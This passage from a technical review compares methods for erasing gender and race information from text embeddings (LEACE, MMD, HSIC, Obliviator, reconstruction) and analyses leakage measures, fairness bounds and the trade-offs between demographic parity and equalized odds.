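MMD training alone left a lot of gender information in the biography embeddings. With 150 of BERT's 768 directions kept, an attacker still scored 82.1%. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to a strong linear signal, since the MMD penalty doesn't explicitly force the group means to be equal.

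The kernel's scale probably contributes. Suppose an embedding has 768 independent coordinates, and 767 of them have a standard deviation of 1 and the same distribution in both groups. In the last coordinate, the group means differ by 0.04 and the standard deviation within each group is 0.01. A linear attacker can identify the group from that coordinate with 97.7% accuracy, because the means are four standard deviations apart. But MMD² with a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth is set from the data is less than one millionth, because 0.04 is small relative to the typical distance between embeddings, about 39.

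LEACE does not depend on this scale. Saillenfest and Lemberger first apply an orthogonal version of it, which removes the one direction along which the two group means differ, and then train LEOPARD on the resulting embeddings. Once the group means are equal, they stay equal under any linear map, so the second stage cannot reintroduce the difference. The table shows the results on frozen BERT embeddings, where guessing scores 53.5% for gender and about 30% for profession.

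| Method | Directions kept | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE alone | 767 | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| MMD alone | 150 | 82.1% | 75.5% |
| MMD alone | 10 | 58.8% | 53.4% |
| LEACE, then MMD | 350 | 67.4% | 72.7% |
| LEACE, then MMD | 250 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| LEACE, then MMD | 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEACE, then MMD | 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| FaRM | – | 58.8% | 55.6% |
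| KRaM | – | 56.4% | 51.4% |

LEACE alone hardly affected this nonlinear attacker, but it made the MMD stage far more effective. MMD alone had to delete all but about 10 directions to bring gender accuracy below 60%. With LEACE first, it could keep 250, and profession accuracy was 17 points higher. At rank 150, profession accuracy still fell from 80.0% to 65.5%, losing more than a quarter of the classifier's advantage over guessing.

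Minimum description length, another measure of erasure, is the number of bits needed to send the gender labels with the help of a classifier that learns along the way. A higher number is supposed to mean better erasure, and FaRM scored 237 kilobits while LEOPARD scored at most 194. But Saillenfest and Lemberger used 100,000 labels, which anyone could send in 100 kilobits without the embeddings. Scores above 100 kilobits show that the classifier made confident mistakes while learning, not how much gender information remained.

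### Where the projection falls short

LEOPARD was less effective at hiding race in DIAL tweets, which were represented by 300-dimensional embeddings from a DeepMoji network fine-tuned for sentiment. FaRM and KRaM both reduced the accuracy of predicting race from 88.0% to 53.7%, while sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8% to 73.9%. Even when LEOPARD kept only 15 directions, race accuracy was still 57.2%, and sentiment accuracy was 70.2%. Running LEACE first helped much less than it did on the biographies, lowering race accuracy only from 75.8% to 73.3% with 75 directions kept.

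The network apparently encodes race mostly in nonlinear patterns, which a projection can remove only by deleting whole directions. In the earlier example, where z is −1 or +1 in group 0 and 0 in group 1, every projection that keeps z also reveals the group. FaRM and KRaM use networks that can reshape the space. On GloVe word vectors, by contrast, LEOPARD did better than both. When it kept 125 of 300 directions, gender accuracy was 51.8%, and the correlation between the vectors' similarities and human ratings fell from 0.70 to 0.64, compared with 0.57 for FaRM and 0.58 for KRaM.

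Larger batches lowered gender accuracy on the biographies. At rank 150 with LEACE first, gender accuracy was 55.9% with batches of 8,192, 59.8% with 2,048 and 63.8% with 512. The smaller batches also kept more profession accuracy, up to 69.1%, so part of the difference reflects the trade-off between removing gender and keeping profession. But a batch of 8,192 at rank 300 gave 63.1% for gender and 71.7% for profession, better than the smallest batch on both. On DIAL, the three batch sizes gave nearly the same results. The number of kernels also mattered more on the biographies than elsewhere. With one Gaussian kernel instead of five, gender accuracy at rank 150 was 61.8%.

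Saillenfest and Lemberger also trained profession classifiers on the erased embeddings and compared the classifiers' decisions for men and women. The parity column shows the difference between men and women in how often the classifier predicts each profession, summed over the 28 professions.

| Method | Profession accuracy | Typical true-positive-rate gap | Correlation of gap with share of women | Summed parity gap |
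|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 15.6 points | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| LEOPARD, rank 350 | 72.7% | 10.4 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| LEOPARD, rank 250 | 70.1% | 10.6 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| LEOPARD, rank 50 | 54.1% | 8.2 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| FaRM | 55.6% | 7.3 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| KRaM | 51.4% | 6.5 | 0.09 | 0.28 |

At rank 250, the classifier's errors hardly followed the existing imbalance between men and women any more, but the typical gap shrank by only a third. On DIAL, LEOPARD at rank 15 reduced the true-positive-rate gap from 15.0 to 5.1 points. KRaM reduced it to 6.6 points, with sentiment accuracy nearly 4 points higher than LEOPARD's.

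The parity column also provides a check on the attacker. Half the summed gap is the total variation distance between the predictions for men and women. At rank 50 this is 0.145, so one could guess gender from the predicted profession alone with about 57% accuracy, averaged over men and women. Saillenfest and Lemberger's attacker had the whole embedding but scored 54.1%, barely above the 53.5% from guessing, so it probably missed information that the embedding still contained.

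### HSIC and its relation to MMD

LEOPARD compares separate groups, so it cannot remove a continuous attribute such as exact age. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) can, because it uses one kernel for the embedding and another for the attribute. It takes the covariance between every kernel feature φi of Z and every kernel feature ψj of S, and adds up the squares:

HSIC = Σi,j Cov(φi(Z), ψj(S))²

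HSIC is zero if Z and S are independent. With characteristic kernels, it is zero only then.

To estimate the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) from n texts, the program makes two n × n tables, one with the similarity of each pair of embeddings and the other with that of each pair of attribute values. It centres both so that every row and column averages zero, multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by n².

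For a binary attribute, HSIC is MMD² multiplied by a number that depends only on the group sizes. Take the one-hot kernel for S, which is 1 if two texts belong to the same group and 0 otherwise. Its two features indicate membership of group 0 and of group 1. Let p0 and p1 be the groups' shares of the data and μ0 and μ1 their average kernel features, as in the definition of MMD. The overall average is μ = p0μ0 + p1μ1. The covariance between the embedding's features and membership of group 1 is

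p1μ1 − p1μ = p1(μ1 − μ) = p0p1(μ1 − μ0)

The covariance with membership of group 0 is the same with the opposite sign. Each has a squared length of p0²p1² · MMD², so

HSIC = 2 · p0² · p1² · MMD²

Using another kernel for a binary attribute changes only the factor 2. With groups of equal size, HSIC is 0.125 · MMD². With a 90/10 split it is 0.0162 · MMD², so a λ chosen on balanced data would give a penalty almost eight times weaker for the same difference between the groups. If the smaller group made up 1% of the data, the penalty would be more than 600 times weaker. Dividing HSIC by p0²p1² corrects this.

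The standard benchmarks hardly show how group imbalance weakens the HSIC penalty. Men make up 53.7% of Bias in Bios, which weakens the penalty by only 1%, and a 63/37 split in one version of DIAL weakens it by 13%. With more than two groups, HSIC weights each group's distance from the overall average by the square of the group's share, so small groups contribute very little. LEOPARD instead sums MMD² over all pairs of groups, weighting each pair equally. Both penalties share MMD's sensitivity to bandwidth and scale.

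### Linear erasure in a kernel's feature space

A kernel can also extend a linear method directly. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) applies RLACE to the kernel features of each embedding instead of to the embedding itself. RLACE is the game between a linear predictor of S and a projection that deletes the direction the predictor uses.

An exact solution takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of texts, so they approximated the features with a much shorter list. They then trained a network to find, for each text, an ordinary embedding whose kernel features were as close as possible to the projected ones.

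Ravfogel and colleagues tested kernel erasure on gender in GloVe and BERT embeddings. After ordinary linear erasure, a kernel classifier still recovered gender with more than 99% accuracy. Kernel erasure prevented classifiers that used the same kernel from recovering gender, but classifiers with other kernels still could. They conclude that complete nonlinear erasure remains an open problem.

The example with z = ±1 and z = 0 shows why. With the kernel (1 + ab)², the groups' average features differ only in z². Deleting this feature makes the averages equal, so no linear predictor can use the remaining features to tell the groups apart. But those features still include a multiple of z, which an attacker can square to identify every group correctly. Akbari and colleagues explain that such methods stop linear attackers in the chosen feature space but not nonlinear ones.

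MMD and HSIC penalties avoid this problem in principle because they apply a characteristic kernel to the finished embedding Z.

### Obliviator: erasure in many small rounds

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, alternates between two steps:

1. A small encoder with one hidden layer learns to minimise HSIC(Z,S) minus weighted HSIC terms that reward dependence on the original embedding F and on the round's own input. If task labels are available, another term rewards dependence on Y.
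2. An eigenvalue problem finds smooth functions of Z that have the strongest covariance with F, the round's input and Y, but zero covariance with the kernel features of S. The values of the strongest functions become the input to the next round.

The second step makes the useful content easier for the next encoder to find and keep. Rounds continue until attackers come close to chance.

Akbari and colleagues also tried training a single encoder without the second step. Accuracy on gender and profession first fell, then levelled off and oscillated, and gender never reached chance. With a four-layer encoder, neural-network attackers scored no better than guessing, but a support vector machine (SVM), a kernel-based classifier, scored about 80%. After the eigenvalue step reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the SVM, so the information had still been present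 and the networks had failed only because it was hard to learn.

The Obliviator paper reports the highest accuracy that any of ten attackers (three neural networks and seven SVMs) achieved in predicting the protected attribute. On fine-tuned BERT, the best competing method left this accuracy 12 points above chance for DIAL mentions, 13 for DIAL sentiment and 14 for Bias in Bios. On frozen BERT without task labels, the gaps were 12, 9 and 8 points, respectively. Obliviator reduced attacker accuracy to near chance in all these settings and kept more task accuracy than the competing methods at every level of leakage.

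The gaps are much larger than in earlier tests. In Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi's test on the mention task, a single small network predicted race from fine-tuned FaRM representations with an F1 score only 0.3 points above the guessing baseline.

Removing the last few points of leakage takes most of the time. On fine-tuned BERT embeddings of biographies, Obliviator with task labels took 43 seconds to reduce gender-prediction accuracy from 99.4% to 70%. Reducing it from 63% to chance took more than an hour and a half, about 95% of the total time.

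Akbari and colleagues also measured gaps between groups in the classifiers' decisions. On frozen BERT, the typical true-positive-rate gap fell from 15.7 to 4.6 points, but the average parity gap per profession fell only from 2.04 to 1.47 percentage points. Summed over 28 professions, the remaining parity gap is 0.41, so by the earlier calculation, the predicted profession alone would allow about 60% accuracy on gender. If this figure comes from fully erased embeddings, even the ten attackers missed some remaining gender information, but Akbari and colleagues say only that they measured it after erasure. On DIAL mentions, the average gap fell from 0.219 to 0.006, which is consistent with chance.

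### Larger language models and skewed samples

Akbari and colleagues repeated the biography experiment on frozen embeddings from GPT-2, a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model and a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. GPT-2 gave about the same trade-off as BERT, while LLaMA and DeepSeek gave clearly better ones. With task labels, DeepSeek's profession accuracy fell only mildly as gender accuracy approached chance. FaRM and KRaM did not show the same steady improvement, and on GPT-2 both reduced profession accuracy almost to chance.

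Akbari and colleagues conclude that more capable models separate gender from profession better. But those models also have larger embeddings, with 2,048 numbers for LLaMA and 4,096 for DeepSeek compared with 768 for the other two, so size could explain the result instead of capability. With any model, removing gender information also removes some information about profession as long as the two are associated in the data.

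Erasing race removed more sentiment information when the training sample was skewed. In a test on DIAL, Akbari and colleagues used DeepMoji embeddings without task labels and varied how closely race and sentiment were associated. In the 80% split, 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad tweets were in African-American English.

| Split | Sentiment accuracy before erasure | After erasure, race accuracy 65% | After erasure, race accuracy 55% |
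|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

Hiding race reduced sentiment accuracy by less than one point with balanced data, but by almost 15 points with the most skewed data. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to a biased estimate of HSIC from the skewed sample. The estimate may be accurate for the sample, where sentiment reveals race, but the sample misrepresents the population. The method then removes sentiment information that would not have revealed race elsewhere. Developers therefore need erasure data that resemble the people the system will serve, and a larger sample with the same skew would not help.

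### Reconstruction with an HSIC penalty

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, keep the HSIC penalty but preserve content by reconstruction. An encoder compresses F into an embedding Z of 512 numbers, and a decoder rebuilds F from Z and S. The loss is

‖F − decoder(Z, S)‖² + λ · HSIC(Z, S)

The decoder receives S for the same reason as in the earlier reconstruction methods. The encoder adds no noise, and training uses no task labels, adversary or inner loop.

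The program scales each embedding Z to length 1 before computing HSIC, so that the encoder cannot lower the penalty by shrinking Z. The penalty therefore cannot detect information about the protected attribute in the length of Z, which an attacker with the unscaled embedding could use.

A theorem describes the ideal outcome. It assumes that each frozen embedding comes from two ingredients, F = f(U, S), where U is all the content other than the protected attribute. U must be independent of S, and different ingredients must always produce different embeddings. If Z is independent of S and the decoder rebuilds F perfectly, then

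I(F;Z) = H(F|S) = H(U)

and no other noiseless embedding independent of S contains more information about F. The proof uses the identity behind the reconstruction bound, with F in place of the text. When Z is independent of S, I(Z;F) equals I(Z;F|S), which is H(F|S) − H(F|Z,S), and perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero.

The assumption that U is independent of S is doubtful for biographies, where content such as profession is associated with gender. Suppose 10% of the men and 40% of the women are nurses. An encoder could give each person a number Z, spread evenly between 0 and 1 within each gender, with the male nurses below 0.1 and the female nurses below 0.4. Z is then independent of gender, and Z and gender together determine who is a nurse. But Z alone does not show whether a person at 0.3 is a female nurse or a man in another job. An embedding can therefore meet both conditions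 of the theorem and still predict profession poorly.

Simai and colleagues call the assumption idealised and tested it on synthetic data by gradually strengthening the link between S and one of three content variables. Attackers trying to predict S from Z stayed at chance throughout. As the link strengthened, Z lost information about the linked variable but kept almost all information about the other two.

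The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will reach either condition, so the experiments have to show how close it comes. The table compares the method with Obliviator on Bias in Bios at about the same gender accuracy, which would be 53.7% from guessing.

| Frozen embeddings | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, reconstruction and HSIC | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
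| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56% without task labels, 61% with |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56% to 65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50% to 70% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66% to 74% |

On BERT, the new method used no task labels but kept 13 points more profession accuracy than Obliviator did with them. It lost about 6 points from the 80.5% accuracy of the original embeddings. Compared with Obliviator with task labels, it did equally well on DIAL mentions and better on DIAL sentiment at low leakage. It took about 9 minutes on the BERT biographies, while 15 rounds of Obliviator without task labels were projected to take 25.

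The DeepSeek row fits poorly with Akbari and colleagues' claim of only mild degradation. Profession accuracy on the original embeddings was 84.8%, so even 70% is a loss of about 15 points. Simai and colleagues ran Obliviator themselves, possibly with less suitable settings. They report the best of five training runs for every method, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

Some dependence on S remains after erasure. Simai and colleagues tested for it on 20 separate samples of held-out DIAL tweets, using a test that should give a false positive about 5% of the time. With 1,000 tweets per sample, the test detected dependence in every sample of the original BERT embeddings and in none of the erased ones. With 5,000 tweets, it detected dependence in 13 of the 20 erased samples for the mention data and 10 of the 20 for the sentiment data. The remaining dependence on race is therefore weak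 enough that detecting it takes thousands of tweets.

### Keeping HSIC high does not keep all the information

Obliviator uses HSIC both to remove S and to preserve content. Simai and colleagues argue that HSIC is suitable only for removing S. With characteristic kernels, HSIC is zero exactly when mutual information is zero, because each is zero only under independence. Above zero, the two measures can rank embeddings differently. For example, scaling down Z lowers HSIC at a fixed bandwidth but leaves mutual information unchanged.

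Fixing the overall scale of Z does not solve the problem. Suppose F has two independent coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, and the task depends on the second. Let Z contain scaled versions of both, with variances a² and b² that must add up to 1. With linear kernels,

HSIC(F, Z) = 100a² + b²

HSIC is largest when a = 1 and b = 0, so maximising it removes the coordinate that the task needs. Any Z with both a and b above zero would preserve all the information. Akbari and colleagues recognise that their optimisation tends to discard weaker signals like this one, so they include several HSIC terms. A signal that is weak in one term may be stronger in another.

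Squared reconstruction error also gives more weight to coordinates with large variance. But dropping the second coordinate always makes reconstruction worse, whereas it increases HSIC, which Obliviator's preservation terms maximize. This difference may explain much of the improvement over Obliviator, although the two methods also differ in encoder training and dimension reduction. Replacing only Obliviator's preservation terms with reconstruction would test this explanation directly.

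### The same method against different attackers

The leakage figures in these papers come from attackers of very different strength. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained a standard scikit-learn network for at most 20 passes and averaged five runs. Akbari and colleagues took the highest score from their ten attackers. Simai and colleagues used a network with five hidden layers and took the highest score from three runs.

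Papers report different gender accuracies after erasure with FaRM. On frozen BERT embeddings of biographies, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi measured 55.6%, and Saillenfest and Lemberger measured 58.8% with their own implementation. Akbari and colleagues found that every competing method, including FaRM, left gender accuracy at least 8 points above chance, or about 62%. Differences between implementations may explain part of the variation, but the first two groups found almost the same profession accuracy, 55.8% and 55.6%.

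A simple classifier can predict a protected attribute more accurately than a strong neural network. Simai and colleagues tested their DIAL mention embeddings with both. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which looks up the most similar texts with known labels, predicted race with 57.3% accuracy, compared with 52.9% for a four-layer network.

LEOPARD's 65.5% profession accuracy at 55.9% gender accuracy is therefore not comparable with Obliviator's 56% and 61% at a similar gender accuracy, because a stronger attacker would probably have found more gender information in LEOPARD's embeddings. Simai and colleagues' method kept 74% profession accuracy at about the same gender accuracy against a stronger attacker, so comparing LEOPARD with it is more informative. When they ran LEOPARD against that attacker, it also had a worse trade-off than their method.

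## What a small penalty implies for decisions, and what independence costs

To limit how differently a later classifier can treat the two groups, developers need an upper bound on the total variation distance (TV) between P0 and P1. Of the quantities behind the three penalties, only mutual information provides such a bound.

### From mutual information to the parity gap

If Z is independent of the protected attribute, the demographic parity gap is zero for every classifier built on Z. For groups of equal size, a small positive mutual information still limits the gap. M denotes the distribution of all embeddings, which is half P0 and half P1.

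1. Mutual information is the average KL divergence of the two groups from M: I(Z;S) = ½ · KL(P0‖M) + ½ · KL(P1‖M).
2. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, KL(P‖Q) is at least 2 · TV(P,Q)².
3. M lies halfway between the groups, so its TV from each of them is half the TV between them. Each divergence is therefore at least TV²/2, and so is their average.

Rearranging gives

TV ≤ √(2 · I(Z;S))

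TV caps both the parity gap and the best attacker's accuracy, ½ + TV/2, so mutual information limits both.

| I(Z;S) in nats | Largest possible parity gap | Best possible attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.02 | 51% |
| 0.0072 | 0.12 | 56% |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 60% |
| 0.125 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 100% |

Mutual information of 0.0072 nats (about 0.01 bits) is 1% of the most an embedding can reveal about a binary attribute, but it still allows a classifier to accept 56% of one group and 44% of the other. This limit on the gap is nearly exact at this size, because an embedding that always makes one of the groups 56% likely has mutual information of 0.0072 nats. When outcomes are rare, even 0.005 nats allows a program to shortlist 4% of one group and 1% of the other, which is a small gap but a fourfold ratio.

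The limit is weaker when the groups differ in size. If the groups' shares of the data are p0 and p1, the same steps give TV ≤ √(I(Z;S)/(2 · p0 · p1)). With a 90/10 split, 0.0072 nats allows a parity gap of 0.20 instead of 0.12. Gupta and colleagues prove a limit of this kind for groups of any size. They also correct a common justification for information penalties, that no later processing of Z can add information about S. This is true, but it doesn't by itself limit the parity gap.

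MMD offers no comparable limit, and an attacker's score gives only a lower bound on TV.

The guarantee also holds only for the true mutual information, and the estimates used in training can be too low. An estimate of 0.0072 nats therefore doesn't show that attackers are limited to 56% accuracy. *Fair Representation* (2021) uses TV directly instead of mutual information, calling an embedding α-fair if TV is at most α, but nobody can calculate TV for a real text encoder either.

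### The cost when base rates differ

Suppose 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 have Y = 1. A classifier whose predictions are independent of S must predict 1 for the same share r of each group. It misclassifies at least |0.8 − r| of group 1 and at least |r − 0.2| of group 0, because each error changes the number of positive predictions by only one. These two shares add up to at least 0.6 for every r, so if the groups are the same size, the overall error rate is at least 30%. Predicting Y from S alone, without the text, would give an error rate of only 20%.

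In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon prove the general result. With base rates b0 and b1, and error rates Err0 and Err1 in the two groups, any classifier satisfies

Err0 + Err1 ≥ |b1 − b0| − parity gap

With full independence the parity gap is zero, so at least one group has an error rate of at least half the base-rate difference. The theorem does not specify which group. If group 0 is only 10% of the population, the classifier with the fewest errors overall sets r to 0.8. It can then classify everyone in group 1 correctly and misclassify 60% of group 0, with an overall error rate of only 6%.

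The proof uses only how often the classifier predicts 1, so the limit is the same whether an adversary, an information estimate or a kernel made Z independent of S. A classifier that read the text directly would also face it. The penalty weight λ only sets how much dependence remains. In the example, allowing a parity gap of 0.12 lowers the minimum average error from 30% to 24%.

The inequality also gives a quick check on published results. If a classifier is 90% accurate in both groups on these data, its parity gap must be at least 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and an attacker could predict S with at least 70% accuracy from the prediction alone. Elazar and Goldberg's skewed tweets had these base rates. Training against five adversaries lowered sentiment accuracy on them from 79.5% to 71.5%, close to 70%, the highest accuracy possible under full independence if the test tweets had the same skew. On the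 balanced versions of DIAL the base rates are equal, so the theorem requires no loss of accuracy, and results on those benchmarks understate how much accuracy erasure would lose on most real data.

Zhao and Gordon used an adversary to test the trade-off on US census records. The task was to predict whether a person had an income of at least $50,000 a year, as 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women did. The last column shows the minimum set by the inequality.

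| λ | Parity gap | Sum of the groups' error rates | Difference between them | Minimum sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.115 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 | 0.106 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.106 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.112 | 0.169 |

Up to λ = 5, the adversary removed more than four fifths of the parity gap for a small increase in error. At λ = 50, errors rose sharply and the gap hardly changed. The results are consistent with Zhao and Gordon's theory, as they say, but their theorem doesn't explain the extra errors, because the undefended classifier already made more errors than the minimum for perfect parity, 0.197. The extra errors probably occur because a large penalty damages the features.

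### Equal selection rates and equal true-positive rates

Requiring equal rates of positive predictions can also force the classifier to treat qualified people differently depending on their group. The table again uses base rates of 20% in group 0 and 80% in group 1, and shows the most accurate classifier for each of three values of r. The false-positive rate is the share of people with Y = 0 for whom the classifier predicts 1.

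| Share predicted 1 in each group | True-positive rate, group 0 and group 1 | False-positive rate, group 0 and group 1 | Error rate, group 0 and group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100%, 25% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 60% |
| 50% | 100%, 62.5% | 37.5%, 0% | 30%, 30% |
| 80% | 100%, 100% | 75%, 0% | 60%, 0% |

At r = 50% the error rates are equal, but the classifier accepts every qualified member of group 0 and rejects more than a third of those in group 1. At r = 80% the true-positive rates are equal, but the classifier accepts three quarters of the unqualified people in group 0. Equal selection rates and equal true-positive rates can therefore coexist, but adding equal false-positive rates is impossible unless the predictions carry no information about Y.

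*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* discusses equal error rates as another option. Like equality within task labels, this criterion does not rule out a perfect classifier.

### Independence within each task label

Comparing only people with the same task label removes the forced errors. It is a different goal, though, so someone has to decide which one fits the task. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, derive the choice from how the data arose. They start from the requirement that a prediction should stay the same if the attribute S had been different and everything not caused by S had stayed fixed. Nobody observes such alternative texts, so they work out what the requirement implies for ordinary data:

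- If the label shapes the text, as when a reviewer's opinion determines what the reviewer writes, predictions must be independent of S within each label.
- If the text shapes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and Y and S are associated only through a common cause, predictions must be independent of S overall.
- If the text shapes the label but the association arises from how someone selected the sample, independence within labels applies again, provided that the association is entirely spurious.

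By this reasoning, predicting profession from a biography calls for independence within each label, because people write biographies to describe a profession they already have. A recruiter scores a CV after reading it, so overall independence may fit better there. When S is a protected attribute, independence within each label is called equalized odds, and overall independence is called demographic parity. Veitch and colleagues leave open whether causal structure should determine the ethical choice between them.

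They fine-tuned BERT with two MMD penalties on the classifier's predictions. The marginal penalty compares the two groups overall. The conditional penalty adds up a separate comparison for each task label:

R = MMD(S=0, Y=0 against S=1, Y=0) + MMD(S=0, Y=1 against S=1, Y=1)

One test measured how often a review's predicted star rating changed when a random attribute S was switched. The test used Amazon clothing reviews in which the words "the" and "a" were altered according to S, which was associated with the star rating. With the conditional penalty, which fits this case, as few as 1.4% of predictions changed, with little loss of accuracy. With the marginal penalty, the lowest figure was 2.8%, and strong penalties greatly reduced accuracy. In a more natural test, where the label was the product category and S was the reviewer's sentiment, the marginal penalty made the classifier more sensitive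 to changes in sentiment words.

None of these attributes was protected, so the experiments support the principle more than any particular use of it. Both conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, so a classifier can satisfy the right one and still change its prediction when the attribute changes in an individual text.

Post-hoc erasure can aim for the same goal. He et al. adapted LEACE to equalise the group means within each task label, and compared the adapted method with the original on their chest X-rays. A linear classifier detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.907 before erasure, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.865 after the adapted method. An attacker who knew the diagnosis could detect chest tubes about equally well after either method (0.771 and 0.767), so LEACE reduced diagnostic performance more without giving extra protection within diagnoses. On 85 pairs of attributes in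 face photographs, the adapted method had a clear advantage only where the two attributes were strongly associated.

The conditional goal requires enough texts labelled for both Y and S in every combination of the two. On Bias in Bios, a conditional penalty has to compare a pair of groups for each of the 28 professions. Rappers make up 0.35% of the biographies, so a batch of 8,192 contains about 29 of them and a batch of 64 usually contains none. The contrastive loss in *Conditional Supervised Contrastive Learning for Fair Text Classification* (2022) also targets equalized odds and likewise needs comparable texts with the same label.

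### Matching texts that differ only in the attribute

Embeddings that serve a search engine have no task label, so Deng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Assisted Content Conditional Debiasing for Fair Text Embedding*, condition on the content of the text. They had ChatGPT and Gemini rewrite sentences from news commentary in male, female and neutral versions, which gave about 43,000 sets from each model. Over ten rounds, they improved the rewriting by finding sentences where the model had failed, correcting one by hand and adding it to the prompt.

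They then fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa so that the male and female versions would lie equally far from the neutral one:

‖f(male) − f(neutral)‖ = ‖f(female) − f(neutral)‖

A second loss term keeps the neutral embeddings where the original model placed them. Deng and colleagues keep gender information on purpose, because the embedding of a text about a father should still show that it is about a father. They want to break associations such as the one between women and raising children.

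Their theorem equates equal distances with conditional independence between gender and the content that the embedding represents. It does not make Z independent of gender given the content. If the neutral text is at 0, the male version at +1 and the female version at −1, both versions are equally far from the neutral text, but an attacker can always identify the gender. Equal distances also don't ensure equal treatment in a search, because a query at 0.5 is three times as far from the female version as from the male one.

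A weight β on the second term controls the trade-off between debiasing and language ability. As Deng and colleagues increased β, a measure of language ability rose from 64.4 to 84.3 and the fairness score fell from 57.6 to 51.0. They read the fall as a loss of fairness. Both measures appear to come from StereoSet, a test of stereotypes, and if the fairness score is StereoSet's own stereotype score, on which 50 is ideal, the fall was an improvement. They chose β = 1, which gave the best combined score. In a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, male and female texts formed separate clusters before training and mixed afterwards, but such a plot is weak evidence that they are also mixed in the full embeddings, which have hundreds of dimensions.

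The matching is imperfect. One of their example sentences turns former Argentine president Néstor Kirchner into a woman's "wife and predecessor", which changes the content as well as the gender. Attributes such as dialect or age would be harder to swap because no short list of words expresses them.

### Whether to preserve differences in base rates

Equality within labels leaves existing differences between the groups in place. With base rates of 80% and 20%, a perfect classifier satisfies it by accepting 80% of one group and 20% of the other. If the labels record past hiring decisions by recruiters who discriminated, the classifier continues the discrimination and still passes the test. By contrast, He and colleagues treat whatever the diagnosis reveals about a chest tube as permitted, since the hospital shares the embeddings to make the diagnosis possible.

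A defender of equality within labels can answer that removing S from the embedding does not correct the labels. A classifier trained on an independent embedding still learns from the recruiters' decisions. Its selection rates must be equal across groups, but it cannot identify which applicants the recruiters wronged. If the labels are correct, as with a confirmed diagnosis, forcing equal rates causes missed illnesses or false alarms. Someone who distrusts the labels can collect better ones, or adjust the final decision openly where the law allows it.

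This answer depends on somebody making that correction. It is convincing where an outside check, such as a laboratory test, confirms the label. It is much weaker when the label is a hiring decision or an arrest, or when an organisation publishes embeddings without knowing how others will use them. In those cases the argument for overall independence is stronger, if users accept the errors it causes.

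### Whether hiding the attribute makes predictions fairer

In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (2022), Shen, Han and colleagues compared eight methods on skewed DIAL tweets and on Bias in Bios. They trained small encoders on top of frozen DeepMoji and BERT embeddings, with five runs per method. For each encoder, they measured the typical true-positive-rate gap and the accuracy of a new nonlinear attacker.

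Some of the methods do not try to hide the protected attribute S. FairBatch changes how often training uses examples from each group, EO-GLB reweights the groups' losses, and Gate gives S to the classifier directly. The two contrastive methods push members of the same group apart, either overall or within each task label.

| Method | Gap, tweets | Leakage, tweets | Gap, biographies | Leakage, biographies |
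|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 38.8 | 87.9% | 14.9 | 98.0% |
| INLP | 14.4 | 86.7% | 11.4 | 97.6% |
| Three diverse adversaries | 9.6 | 78.8% | 9.4 | 88.6% |
| FairBatch | 9.4 | 88.4% | 10.5 | 98.0% |
| EO-GLB | 9.9 | 85.7% | 11.6 | 97.2% |
| Gate | 9.9 | 100% | 9.6 | 100% |
| Contrastive, overall | 11.9 | 54.2% | 15.7 | 76.3% |
| Contrastive, within labels | 15.9 | 80.1% | 14.8 | 84.9% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that hiding the protected attribute does not imply fairer predictions. Across all runs, the correlation between hiding the attribute and fair predictions was 0.072 on the tweets and −0.222 on the biographies. Gate revealed the attribute completely and still had one of the smallest gaps on both datasets. The overall contrastive method hid gender best on the biographies but had the largest gap.

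The correlations depend heavily on the choice of methods. Gate leaks by design, so including it lowers any correlation. No method reached independence on the biographies, where the lowest leakage was 76.3%. Independence would not guarantee equal true-positive rates anyway, and Shen and colleagues did not report parity gaps. Saillenfest and Lemberger add that the true-positive-rate gap may be a poor measure when Y and S are highly correlated, because strong debiasing then inevitably harms the task. The results show that partial erasure is an unreliable way to equalise true-positive rates, and that developers can equalise them without any erasure.

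Within a single method, stronger erasure tends to make predictions fairer. Akbari and colleagues found that the parity gap and the true-positive-rate gap both shrank on DIAL sentiment as Obliviator removed more information about race. Simai and colleagues repeated the test with their reconstruction method on BERT. At a parity gap of about 0.03, their method kept roughly 69% sentiment accuracy, compared with 60% for Obliviator without task labels and 67% with them. At a true-positive-rate gap of about 0.04, it kept roughly 70%, while Obliviator without task labels barely reached 60%. These newer methods come much closer to independence than most methods in the 2022 comparison, which may explain part of the difference.

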